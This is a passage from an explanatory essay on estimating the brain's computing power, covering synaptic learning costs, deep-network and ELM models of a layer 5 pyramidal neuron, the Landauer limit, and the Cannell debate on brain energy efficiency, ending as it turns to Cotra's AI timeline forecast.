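Simulating learning takes extra operations and memory. A common rule strengthens a synapse when the receiving neuron fires just after a spike arrives, and weakens it when the order is reversed. A computer can keep one fading trace of recent firing for each neuron. When a spike arrives, the computer multiplies the receiving neuron's trace by a learning rate and adds the result to the synapse's strength. It makes a similar update when the receiving neuron fires. At 3 to 5 FLOPs per update and two updates per event, this would take 6e13 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

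Slow learning takes less compute to model. If a synapse changes only after averaging over many minutes, as Bartol and colleagues propose, a model could use an elaborate learning rule and run it only occasionally. A rule that took 1,000 FLOPs per synapse and ran every ten minutes would need 1.7e14 to 1.7e15 FLOP/s.

Learning may also need more precision than using what was learned. Suppose an experience should strengthen a synapse by 0.2%, but the next available strength is 17% higher. Rounding would discard the change every time. A synapse could instead make the full jump at random, about once in 85 experiences. Engineers usually store more digits, often training networks with 16-bit arithmetic but keeping a 32-bit copy of each weight. Adam, a popular training algorithm, adds two running averages per weight. Three 32-bit numbers per synapse would take 1.2 to 12 petabytes, 20 times as much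 as the strengths alone.

Real synapses may have hidden variables like these. Bartol and colleagues found that the width of the spine's neck also matched closely within pairs but was only weakly related to head size, so synapses seem to control at least two features separately. Extra variables could also help preserve memories. Barrett and van Rossum note that when synapses have a limited number of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones. Some models protect old memories by giving each synapse a chain of variables, each of which changes more slowly than the one before.

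Ten such variables, at 4.7 bits each, would raise the memory requirement to between 590 terabytes and 5.9 petabytes. They would add much less compute. If each variable needed updating half as often as the one before, the total number of updates would be less than twice the number for a single variable, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on stays below 2.

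## A single neuron modelled as a deep network

Most of the estimates so far treat a neuron as a simple adder with a threshold, which modellers call a point neuron because it has no shape. If a real neuron's dendrites process signals on the way to the cell body, a compute figure based on synaptic events could be far too low. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that this is the case. In that study, imitating one simulated neuron took a seven-layer network. Applying the result to every neuron in the brain gives about 2e21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

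### Dendrites and NMDA receptors

An input far out on a dendrite changes the voltage in its own stretch of branch, and the change weakens as it spreads towards the cell body. A model could account for this weakening by giving distant synapses smaller weights, but that would not capture the interactions between inputs on the same branch. These inputs affect one another because some channels in the membrane open or close according to the local voltage. Branches can also produce their own spikes. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

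NMDA receptors strengthen this interaction. Excitatory synapses in the cortex typically have two main kinds of receptor, AMPA and NMDA. AMPA receptors open when transmitter arrives, whatever the voltage. NMDA receptors also need transmitter, but pass little current unless the voltage around them is already raised. A synapse active alone therefore gets little current from its NMDA receptors. If several neighbouring synapses are active at about the same time, they raise the voltage together, and their NMDA receptors let in more current, which raises it further. As a result, their combined effect can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

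NMDA receptors are also slow. In the simulation Beniaguev and his co-authors used, the current through them decayed with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for AMPA receptors. An input can therefore change the effect of another that arrives tens of milliseconds later.

### Seven layers for one cell

Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to imitate an existing computer model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The model divides the cell into small segments, with 12 kinds of ion channel in each dendritic segment, and solves thousands of equations to compute the voltage. The researchers placed one excitatory and one inhibitory input on each segment, 1,278 inputs in all, and made them fire at random, at rates that drifted over time. The networks had to predict from these inputs whether the cell would fire in each millisecond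 and what the voltage in its cell body would be.

They first tried the method on a point neuron with 100 inputs. A network with a single hidden unit matched the neuron, and the network's learned weights showed how fast the neuron's voltage decayed. The layer 5 cell was much harder to match. Networks that connect every unit to every unit in the next layer failed at every depth and width they tried. A temporal convolutional network, in which each unit computes a weighted sum over a recent stretch of the previous layer's activity, succeeded but needed seven layers of 128 units, called channels.

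The network predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911. AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A score of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds because spikes are rare. If a cell fires once a second, a network that wrongly predicts a spike in only 0.2% of the milliseconds without one still predicts two false spikes for every real one.

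When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well, at 0.9913. So the cell's other mechanisms, including occasional calcium spikes in its upper dendrites, account for much less of the difficulty of modelling it. A network modelling a single branch of another cell, with nine NMDA synapses, needed only four hidden units. One of the four responded to synapses activated in order from the tip of the branch inwards. The need for seven layers seems to come from many such branches acting together.

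### From one cell to 2e21 FLOP/s

Carlsmith worked out what the network costs to run, and its lead author told him that the estimate looked about right. He assumed that each unit looks back over 35 milliseconds:

1. **First layer.** 1,278 inputs × 35 milliseconds × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiply-adds.
2. **Six more layers.** 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiply-adds.
3. **One cell.** The total is about 1e7 multiply-adds for each millisecond, or 1e10 per second. A multiply-add is two FLOPs, which makes 2e10 FLOP/s.
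4. **Whole brain.** 2e10 × 1e11 neurons = 2e21 FLOP/s, around the physical ceiling that the brain's energy supply sets.

According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the authors' research centre in Jerusalem, simulating one cortical neuron took 600 to 900 point neurons (seven layers of 128 is 896). This count greatly understates the computation involved, because each unit in the network takes in the activity of at least 128 others at 35 different times, whereas a simple point neuron needs about ten FLOPs per millisecond. The network uses as many FLOPs as two million point neurons.

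The last step of the calculation treats every neuron as a large layer 5 pyramidal cell, but most of the brain's neurons are much smaller granule cells in the cerebellum. Counting only the cortex's 1.9e10 neurons gives 4e20 FLOP/s, and many cortical neurons are also smaller than the simulated cell.

Human cells may need larger networks than rat cells. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares simulated human and rat cells from cortical layers 2 and 3. With 128 units per layer, the networks predicted the human cell's spikes less accurately than the rat cell's at every network depth. The paper attributes this to the human cell's larger and more complicated dendritic tree, and to its NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage.

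### Smaller networks for the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound, because their training might have missed a much smaller one. They released their data so that others could look for one. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found several much smaller networks that fit the same simulated cell at least as well, in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023).

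The ELM neuron model keeps a small set of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. Every millisecond, a network with one hidden layer updates the memory based on its current contents and the new inputs. The model therefore carries its state forward, as the cell does, whereas a convolutional network has no memory and must recompute the cell's state from past inputs every millisecond. A second version, the Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs along each stretch of dendrite and passes on only the totals.

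These models use each parameter for about one multiply-add per millisecond. The table uses this rule to convert parameter counts into compute. All five models score at least 0.991.

| Model of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 1e11 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | About 10 million | 2e10 | 2e21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 5e8 | 5e19 |
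| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1e8 | 1e19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 2e7 | 2e18 |
| Smallest adequate Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 1e7 | 1e18 |

The last row still overstates the compute required. The smallest model has 45 branches with 65 synapses each, so 2,925 of its parameters are synaptic weights, which a computer needs only when a spike arrives. The inputs all fade at the same rate, so one running total per branch can replace a separate record for every synapse. The other 2,400 parameters take about 4,800 FLOPs per millisecond, or 5e6 FLOP/s. That is 5e17 FLOP/s for 1e11 cells, and 9e16 for the cortex alone. Spieler and colleagues note that an optimised version could take even fewer FLOPs.

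Within three years, the compute needed to match this cell fell by a factor of about 4,000. Skipping the empty inputs in the original network would account for a factor of less than three. The original network's seven layers therefore reflected both the cell's complexity and how poorly convolutional networks suit the problem. Carlsmith gave the original result little weight in 2020, partly because he thought a smaller network might be enough and partly because no journal had published it. The journal *Neuron* published it in 2021 as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, but a smaller network did turn out to be enough.

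A point-neuron model still fits the cell less well. An integrate-and-fire model fitted to the same data scored only 0.912, and its voltage predictions were off by 2.3 millivolts on average, against 0.7 for the smallest Branch-ELM. Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions needed between 10 and 20 memory units, and that accuracy dropped sharply without the hidden layer. The reduction in model size from summing inputs along branches also depended on knowing which synapses were neighbours. The target was the same simulated rat cell, so a human cell might need a larger model.

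### The signalling bottleneck and the tree

There are also general reasons to expect a neuron to take less compute to model than its biology suggests. Carlsmith credits two of them to Dario Amodei, who advised his project. The first is that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that sends the same signals plays the same part in the brain, even if it leaves out everything else.

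Three successive models of the layer 5 cell produce nearly the same spikes with very different amounts of computation. Carlsmith guesses, very loosely, that the original simulation takes 1e10 FLOPs per millisecond. The seven-layer network takes 2e7, and the smallest Branch-ELM takes about 5,000. The argument doesn't limit how hard those spikes are to compute.

Amodei's second argument does set a limit. Many forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up a subset of the inputs and applying a non-linear function to the sum, for example one that returns zero for sums below a threshold. Because dendrites form a tree, each sum feeds into only one place further down, so the number of non-linear steps can't exceed the number of inputs.

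In one example, Carlsmith counts 1 FLOP for an addition and 10 for a non-linear function. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs then takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs. If ten dendritic branches each handle 100 inputs, they take 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOPs, and combining their results takes another 20, for a total of 1,120. Each branch adds only 11 FLOPs, so even with one branch for every input, the total would be about 12 times that of the point neuron.

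Without the tree structure, modelling a neuron could take far more compute. If any synapse could interact with any other, the compute might grow with the square of the number of synapses, and a neuron with 10,000 synapses has about 50 million pairs. Adam Marblestone, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this point in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*. He thought the seven-layer result might conflict with the tree argument, and wanted to know how thorough the search for smaller networks had been.

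The Branch-ELM removes much of the conflict, because adding up the inputs along each branch loses almost nothing. It is not a pure tree, though, because its hidden layer connects every branch total to every hidden unit. That layer takes most of the 4,800 FLOPs per millisecond, whereas one non-linear function for each of 45 branches would take about 500. A pure tree might fall short, possibly because spikes that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites let distant branches influence one another.

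### When the cap is loose

The elevenfold cap applies to a model that adds up every input at every time step. The standard formula counts FLOPs only for spikes that arrive, so including the tree can raise its result by much more. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each firing once a second, receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If the neuron has 100 branches and a model has to recompute each of them every millisecond, the branches take 1,100 FLOPs, about a thousand times as many.

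If each neuron had as many branches as inputs, 1e11 neurons would need 1e18 FLOP/s with 1,000 inputs each, or 1e19 FLOP/s with 10,000. The tree argument is therefore evidence against the estimate of 2e21 FLOP/s, but it is consistent with estimates well above Carlsmith's 1e17 FLOP/s.

A model may not have to update every millisecond. Paul Christiano told Open Philanthropy that a model could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then work out all the spikes in that period at once. The neuron's own spikes can't affect its inputs until they have travelled to other cells, so the period can be at least that long. If the Branch-ELM could update every 5 milliseconds without losing accuracy, which nobody has shown, its whole-brain figure would fall from 5e17 to 1e17.

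Complicated dendrites can also do a simple job. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and researchers think its dendrites and cell body compute logarithms, multiplications and additions. A computer can do that arithmetic without modelling the dendrites. Carlsmith also reports an argument that evolution may have recombined simple neurons more than it made each neuron more capable, because the first neurons probably did something simple and human neurons don't look very different from those of simple animals.

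### Why the true cost could be higher

Shaul Druckmann, a neurobiologist at Stanford, is less convinced by the simple tree models. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann*, from 2019, he describes small networks of dendritic units as "really just a guess" about how neurons respond to realistic inputs. Discussing an early version of the seven-layer result, he said that adding other features of real neurons might require many more layers, and that ten would be manageable but 500 would not.

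One of his reasons is that the inputs in such studies are random. Dendrites behave least like simple adders when inputs arrive at neighbouring synapses at about the same time, and there is evidence that this happens in living brains. Random inputs rarely cluster this way, so they may make a neuron look simpler than it is. This objection applies equally to the smaller models and the original one, because they all learned from the same random inputs.

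Druckmann also doubts that the simulations are detailed enough. He says they treat calcium, which moves around inside a cell and affects some of its channels, far too simply. Experiments can't easily check this. A neuron has a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of ion channel, and their locations are very hard to find. Researchers also can't control all of a neuron's inputs at once, so they can't test a model against the full range of what a living cell does.

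Even so, Druckmann told Open Philanthropy that he would be extremely surprised if a working model of human intelligence needed much biophysical detail. He expects such a model to look like a giant network of simple artificial neurons, because computers can produce similar non-linear effects more efficiently in other ways. His disagreement with the tree argument is mostly about whether anyone has shown that neurons are simple, and much less about how much compute human-level AI will take.

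Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether the complexity is useful by trying to teach a real layer 5 cell a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for a high compute figure. Christiano doubts that a cortical neuron could do such a task.

Matching a neuron with a deep network doesn't show that the neuron can do what the network can. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. "Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks" also describes a neuron in which only the synapses in the first layer learn, while the cell's biology fixes all the later weights. Such a neuron would have far fewer ways to adapt to a task than an ordinary seven-layer network.

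### How accurate a model has to be

A neuron that fires once a second sends at most about 10 bits per second. Several experts suggested to Carlsmith that such limits on a neuron's input and output imply that the function connecting them is fairly simple. He thought this might well be a good argument but couldn't see exactly how it worked.

As with the chess move, the number of bits doesn't limit how much computation is involved. By his estimate, a neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. Factoring RSA-240, a number of only about 800 bits, into its two primes took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core. The experiments with the layer 5 cell are better evidence because they directly estimate how much computation the function takes.

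A neuron's output limits how accurate a model of it needs to be. The networks learned to predict the voltage in the cell body at every moment, but other neurons mostly respond to the spikes. The networks also received a record of which synapses were active, so they didn't have to model synaptic failures. In a living brain, those failures can make the same arriving spikes produce different outputs. If that variation is noise, a model needs to match the cell only as closely as the cell's responses to the same input match each other, as with the fly's H1 neuron.

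The compute estimate depends heavily on the required accuracy. The 0.991 standard comes from how well the seven-layer network did, and nobody has derived it from what an animal needs. Meeting it with the smallest Branch-ELM takes about 400 to 1,000 times as much compute as the less accurate integrate-and-fire neuron. For the whole brain, this raises the estimate from roughly 1e15 to 5e17 FLOP/s.

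Networks that perform tasks could show which end of this range is closer to what the brain needs, and researchers have started to build them from ELM neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks in which the number of memory units in each neuron can vary while the connections between neurons stay the same. As the title indicates, the benefit of matching a network's wiring to the layout of its sensory inputs depends on how much each neuron can compute. The same method could test whether a network of complex neurons outperforms a larger network of simple ones that uses the same number of FLOPs.

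## The thermodynamic limit and how efficient the brain is

Modeling every neuron with a seven-layer network gave a brain compute estimate of 2e21 FLOP/s. The brain's heat output provides a check on estimates this large that doesn't depend on how neurons work. Erasing information releases heat, and the brain releases only about 20 watts, which limits how much information it can erase each second. Carlsmith calls this the limit method. The same physics underlies a later dispute about how much more efficient than a brain a computer could become.

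### The least energy that erases a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and a computer resets it to 0 either way. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by one bit. Total entropy can't fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the cell lost. They gain it as heat, and temperature sets the exchange rate between heat and entropy. The least possible heat is the Landauer limit:

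heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is 0.69. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, this is 3e-21 joules. Therefore:

20 joules per second ÷ 3e-21 joules per bit = 7e21 bits erased per second

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that the relevant temperature for the thermodynamic limit is that of the blood and skull, because the brain must shed its heat through them. Using the air temperature of a cool room instead would change the limit by only about 6%.

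David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, is more cautious about the formula. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he points out that it holds for two equally likely states and a single heat bath. In general, the minimum energy is proportional to the drop in entropy, so resetting a cell that held a 1 nine times out of ten would take only 0.47 times as much energy. A brain also constantly takes in new information while its total entropy stays roughly the same, and its parts are correlated. Wolpert thinks a rigorous calculation would take a large research project, but he accepts this one as a first pass.

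### Why erasures are not FLOPs

If the brain worked in ordinary FLOPs, it could do at most 9e20 8-bit multiplications per second, because each one takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, discarding at least 8 bits. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. The most efficient digital multiplier that Carlsmith cites erases 8 × n² bits when it multiplies two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the maximum to about 1e19.

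But the brain may not do anything like a FLOP. Carlsmith illustrates this by adding mortar to his bridge analogy. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and you learn that the old bridge took 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the bridge is brick, you know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but if it is steel, you have learned very little, because steel may need hardly any mortar.

Some calculations don't have to erase anything. A computer that multiplies two non-zero numbers and keeps one of them with the product can recover the other by division, so it has lost no information. In principle, a programmer could build any calculation from reversible steps like this. The machine runs the calculation forwards, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return its working memory to a blank state without erasing it. According to Riedel, a method that Charles Bennett published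 in 1989 makes a program at worst two to three times slower. Even a computation as long as factoring RSA-240 could in theory erase almost nothing, since the number and its two prime factors determine each other.

Wolpert doubts that this gets around the limit. He argues that anyone who wants to reuse the machine has to erase whatever it stored. Riedel replies that only the inputs and outputs need erasing, and that for most interesting calculations the working memory is much larger than either. Riedel's reply seems right for long calculations, because running them backwards clears the working memory.

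So getting from 7e21 erasures to 7e21 FLOP/s takes two more premises, which Carlsmith spells out:

- The smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, on average.
- One FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation, on average.

Neither premise is a law of physics. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, supports the first in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) by pointing to ordinary computers, which rarely do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it. Riedel gives the example of a rock flying towards someone's head. Trillions of photons bounce off the rock towards the eye, and the brain has to turn them into a decision to dodge left or right, discarding nearly all of the information.

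Paul Christiano was less sure. He told Carlsmith that if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the beginning. The best reply is that reversible steps save energy only if the hardware wastes almost none. If each operation already uses thousands of times the Landauer limit, avoiding an erasure saves practically nothing. Whether this reply holds depends on how much energy the brain's parts use.

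### The brain's parts use far more

Physicists often measure such small energies in units of kT, which is 4.3e-21 joules at body temperature. The Landauer limit is 0.69 kT. One ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the limit. By Lennie's estimate, a spike in the human cortex uses 2.4e9 ATP molecules, which is 6e10 kT. Wolpert notes that the complicated machinery behind a spike serves to send a single bit along an axon.

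Lennie's average neuron has 17,500 synapses. Dividing the total energy of a spike among them gives 1.4e5 ATP, or 3.4e6 kT, per synaptic event, which is about 5 million times the Landauer limit. The table shows how many operations per second the brain's 20 watts could power under different assumptions about the energy per operation.

| Energy for one useful operation | Most operations per second |
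|---|---|
| Erasing 1 bit | 7e21 |
| Erasing 8 bits | 9e20 |
| 1 ATP | 2e20 |
| 10 ATP | 2e19 |
| One synaptic event, at 1.4e5 ATP | 1.4e15 |

Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do useful computation equivalent to one FLOP, which would cap the brain at 2e19 FLOP/s. Reaching that cap would require about 14,000 useful operations per synaptic event. Kaplan finds it very implausible that neurons hide so much computation, partly because the neurons of simple animals are not very different from human neurons.

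Evolution can build very efficient machinery. A paper Wolpert co-authored found that ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, use only about 100 times the theoretical minimum energy for the computation they perform. Kaplan's reasons for expecting a gap between the brain and the thermodynamic limit are specific to neurons. A neuron makes its signals large enough to stand out from the noise, which produces heat. It also relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy.

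Michael Frank, an expert on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratory, is the main dissenter. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), he told Carlsmith that some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain's computing, and that too little is known to rule this out. But he saw no sign that biology does what engineers in his field are trying to do.

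The experts otherwise largely agreed. Riedel was very convinced that the brain erases at most about 1e22 bits per second, and thought it very unlikely that reproducing the effect of one erasure takes more than one FLOP. Kaplan called the bound very reasonable but loose, and compared it to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. Wolpert also expected the bound to be a large overestimate. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7e21 FLOP/s. He admits that the more persuasive arguments, about the energy use of neurons, hardly depend on Landauer's principle.

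The bound still rules out some estimates. The highest on the AI Impacts list, 1e28, is more than a million times above it. The seven-layer network's figure of 2e21 is just below the bound, but it would mean the brain uses only 1e-20 joules per FLOP, a tenth of the energy from one ATP molecule. The brain almost certainly isn't performing that many separate operations, so most of the network's arithmetic must be redundant. Much smaller networks later matched the same cell, which fits this conclusion.

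### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

The figure of 5 million times the Landauer limit suggests that computers could eventually become far more efficient than brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, similarly claimed in 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2022 that the gap is about one order of magnitude. He thinks the Landauer limit is the wrong comparison because a synapse does much more than erase a bit.

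Cannell treats a spike arriving at a synapse as an analogue multiply-add, which multiplies a signal by the synapse's strength and adds the result to a total. He assumes about 8 bits of precision for the larger synapses that account for most of the energy. He bases this partly on artificial networks, which need roughly 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, and partly on measurements of synapse size.

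**Reliable bits need more energy.** Cannell estimates the chance that random heat flips a bit as

error rate = e^(−E / kT)

where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. If E is the Landauer limit, the error rate is one half, so the bit is no better than a coin toss. At 0.1 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6e-19 joules), the error rate is 1 to 2%. Fast and dependable computing needs about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times the limit.

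Representing an analogue quantity precisely takes many particles. A synapse represents a quantity by the number of charged particles that cross its membrane. Random variation in a count of N particles is about √N, so the count can express roughly √N distinct values, or ½ log2 N bits. Eight bits of precision therefore require 2^16, or about 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication uses about 1e-15 joules. At 1e14 to 1e15 synaptic events per second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt.

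**Wires use energy too.** The brain has about 1e9 metres of axons and dendrites. Cannell models a wire as a chain of tiles, each a nanometre long, that spend about 1e-19 joules each on every bit that passes. At 10 bits per second, this comes to:

1e18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 1e-19 joules = 1 watt

By this estimate, a device that did the brain's work with ordinary, irreversible parts would need 1 or 2 watts, and the brain uses 10 to 20.

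Cannell concluded that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, computers could keep improving by about that much after matching it. He estimated that this would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace of hardware progress, though AI systems that improved their own hardware might do it much faster. If the brain is already close to the limits, matching it uses up most of the possible improvement, and later progress should be slower.

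### One measurement, four gaps

Lennie's figures put a synaptic event at about 1.5e-14 joules. How far that is above the thermodynamic limit depends on what one thinks the event accomplishes. Yudkowsky's and Cannell's estimates differ on this point, not on how much energy the brain uses.

| What one synaptic event does | Least energy (joules) | The brain uses more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Erases one bit | 3e-21 | 5,000,000 |
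| Multiplies 8-bit numbers digitally, erasing 16 bits | 5e-20 | 300,000 |
| Multiplies at 5 bits, in analogue | 1.6e-17 | 900 |
| Multiplies at 8 bits, in analogue | 1e-15 | 14 |

Precision has a large effect because each extra bit quadruples the number of particles. The best measurements of synapses give at most 4.7 bits, and perhaps 2 or fewer after subtracting noise, so 8 bits seems too high. Cannell argues that synapses need the extra precision for learning, as artificial networks do, but nobody has measured 8 bits in a synapse.

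### The critics and Cannell's replies

A user called DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), accepting that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but denying that a computer has to lose that energy. In principle, the computer can recover most of it when it erases the bit, and only the Landauer minimum has to become heat. The laws of physics also don't require analogue arithmetic. A digital 8-bit multiplication needs at least 0.32 electronvolts, compared with more than 6,000 for Cannell's analogue one. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

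Cannell answered that recovering the energy would make the machine a reversible computer, which almost nobody is trying to build. Brains and today's chips lose all of that energy. He also objected that the 0.32 electronvolt figure leaves out the circuit. The multiplier design that erases 512 bits would use about 500 electronvolts if each reliable bit took 1 electronvolt. That is still less than a tenth of his analogue figure, but it excludes the wires between the parts, which he puts at around 100,000 segments.

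The wires were the weakest part of Cannell's argument. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a LessWrong user who had found the analysis impressive, offered a prize for checking it, and more than 100 comments followed. Several critics with a background in physics objected to the tiles. A short wire in a chip is at practically the same voltage along its whole length, so it holds one bit, not a million copies of it. It loses energy by being charged and discharged like a capacitor. That loss is proportional to the square of the voltage and is unrelated to Landauer's principle.

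Cannell replied that his model predicts the energy that real chip wires use, around 1e-13 joules per bit per millimetre. It does so at 1 volt, but at 0.1 volts the loss falls tenfold in his model and a hundredfold in the capacitor formula. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, one of the four winners also analyzed a type of coaxial cable that would use less energy than Cannell's claimed minimum. Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman, had once given a talk on Cannell's views but became "much more skeptical". He judged the tile model likely invalid, though he still found many of the points about trade-offs in brain design sensible.

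DaemonicSigil also objected that the phrase "thermodynamic limits" suggests a law of nature, while much of Cannell's case concerns what engineers can build. Cannell partly accepted this and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", but he denied that he needed a stronger claim. He compared his argument to showing that a particular bomb test won't set the atmosphere on fire, which doesn't require proving that no future technology could.

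With that qualification, his claim is narrower. If synapses do need 8 bits, conventional hardware probably can't run a copy of the brain's own operations on much less than a watt. If they need only a few bits, it might run one on a hundredth of a watt or less, depending on the wiring.

### Running a brain or doing its job

A more basic objection is that running the brain's computation efficiently is different from doing its tasks efficiently. One commenter on the award post explains this by comparing synaptic operations with FLOP/s. A computer rated at a million FLOP/s will take a million pairs of numbers each second and return a million results. There is no such test for a brain's synaptic operations. We can count them, but we can't tell from the count what a person will be able to do.

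Mental arithmetic is an extreme case of the brain using more energy than a computer. A person who takes a minute to multiply two long numbers uses about 1,200 joules, while a V100 uses 3e-12 joules, which is 4e14 times less. This is weak evidence about the brain's efficiency in general, because evolution had no reason to make people good at multiplying.

Vision gives a fairer comparison. Carlsmith describes EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person and takes 1e9 FLOPs per picture. A V100 running at full speed uses 0.003 joules to do this. People can recognise about ten images a second, and the visual cortex contains very roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex uses the same share of the brain's energy, a person spends 0.02 to 0.2 joules per image, which is 7 to 70 times as much as the chip.

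But the visual cortex also does many other things, such as tracking motion and predicting what comes next. Carlsmith's middle guess is that 1% of its capacity goes to this kind of image classification. He also allows for a classifier that needs 100 times as much compute, since the small one does poorly on unfamiliar photographs. On those assumptions, the chip uses 150 to 1,500 times as much energy as the brain. The comparison therefore depends on a share that nobody can measure. Carlsmith likens estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and wonders whether it has a definite value.

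Cannell cites the growing resemblance between successful artificial networks and brains as evidence that the brain's methods, and not only its parts, are efficient. He calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. It also covers only methods that people have tried. Neurons fire slowly, so the brain can take only a few dozen steps in the time it needs to recognise a face. Evolution therefore could not have used a method that needs thousands of steps in a row, but a computer can use one.

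### The room above human level

The dispute has little bearing on when AI reaches human level. That date depends on how many FLOP/s are enough, what they cost, and when someone finds the right software. Electricity is a small part of the cost. A machine that used 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much power as a brain, would use $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, well below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Cannell himself wrote in 2022 that about 1,000 graphics processors could already run a brain-sized network if people knew how to build it.

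Carlsmith reports that digital computers in 2020 used 1e5 to 1e6 times the Landauer limit for each bit they erased, and that engineers expected progress to level off somewhere between 1e3 and 1e5 times the limit. Energy efficiency could therefore improve anywhere from not at all to a thousandfold, though the forecast is old and draws on a 2015 industry roadmap. Cannell estimated that graphics processors could improve 10 to 100 times. At the pace he assumed, six orders of magnitude in two decades, conventional chips would make that improvement in three to seven years.

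Chips have since become more efficient. Nvidia's B200, which draws about 1,000 watts, uses 1e-13 joules per 4-bit operation. This is 30 times less than a V100, though part of the drop comes from less precise arithmetic, and only about seven times the energy of a synaptic event. But this comparison understates the chip's energy use because it leaves out fetching numbers from memory. Cannell puts this at about 1e-11 joules for one 8-bit value, 700 times the energy of a synaptic event. The largest remaining gains may therefore come from putting memory and arithmetic in the same place, as the brain does.

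Reversible computers could be even more efficient, since the Landauer limit doesn't apply to steps that erase no information. Frank thinks the biggest obstacle is the trade-off between energy efficiency and speed. He expects useful reversible computers to need far more precise engineering than today's best chips, so they are a poor basis for forecasts about the next few years.

Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, energy per operation is a weak limit on what AI could do. A skull can't get rid of much more than 20 watts, but a data centre can use millions. Cannell calculates that a brain running 1,000 times faster would need about 10 kilowatts, which is far too much heat for a head but an ordinary load for one server rack. Energy would limit the number of such systems before it limited their ability. He estimates that the world's entire power output, which he puts at 5 terawatts, could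 run about 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each.

Steven Byrnes, another prize winner, says in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that he thought Cannell was wrong about wires but that the disagreement didn't directly matter for the risk from AI. One of Cannell's critics in the discussion of *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argued that AI systems only slightly better than people could design better hardware, and that a single route to rapid progress is enough. Software is another route. Human brains all use about the same power, but some mathematicians and scientists achieve many times what others do, and energy per operation doesn't explain the difference.

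## How far a different brain figure moves an AI timeline

The best-known attempt to turn a brain compute figure into a date is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's estimate as one of her inputs and found a 50% chance that by 2052 there would be transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her model can also be used to calculate how far the date moves when the brain figure changes, which depends mostly on how fast developers gain compute.

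### Six anchors and a budget

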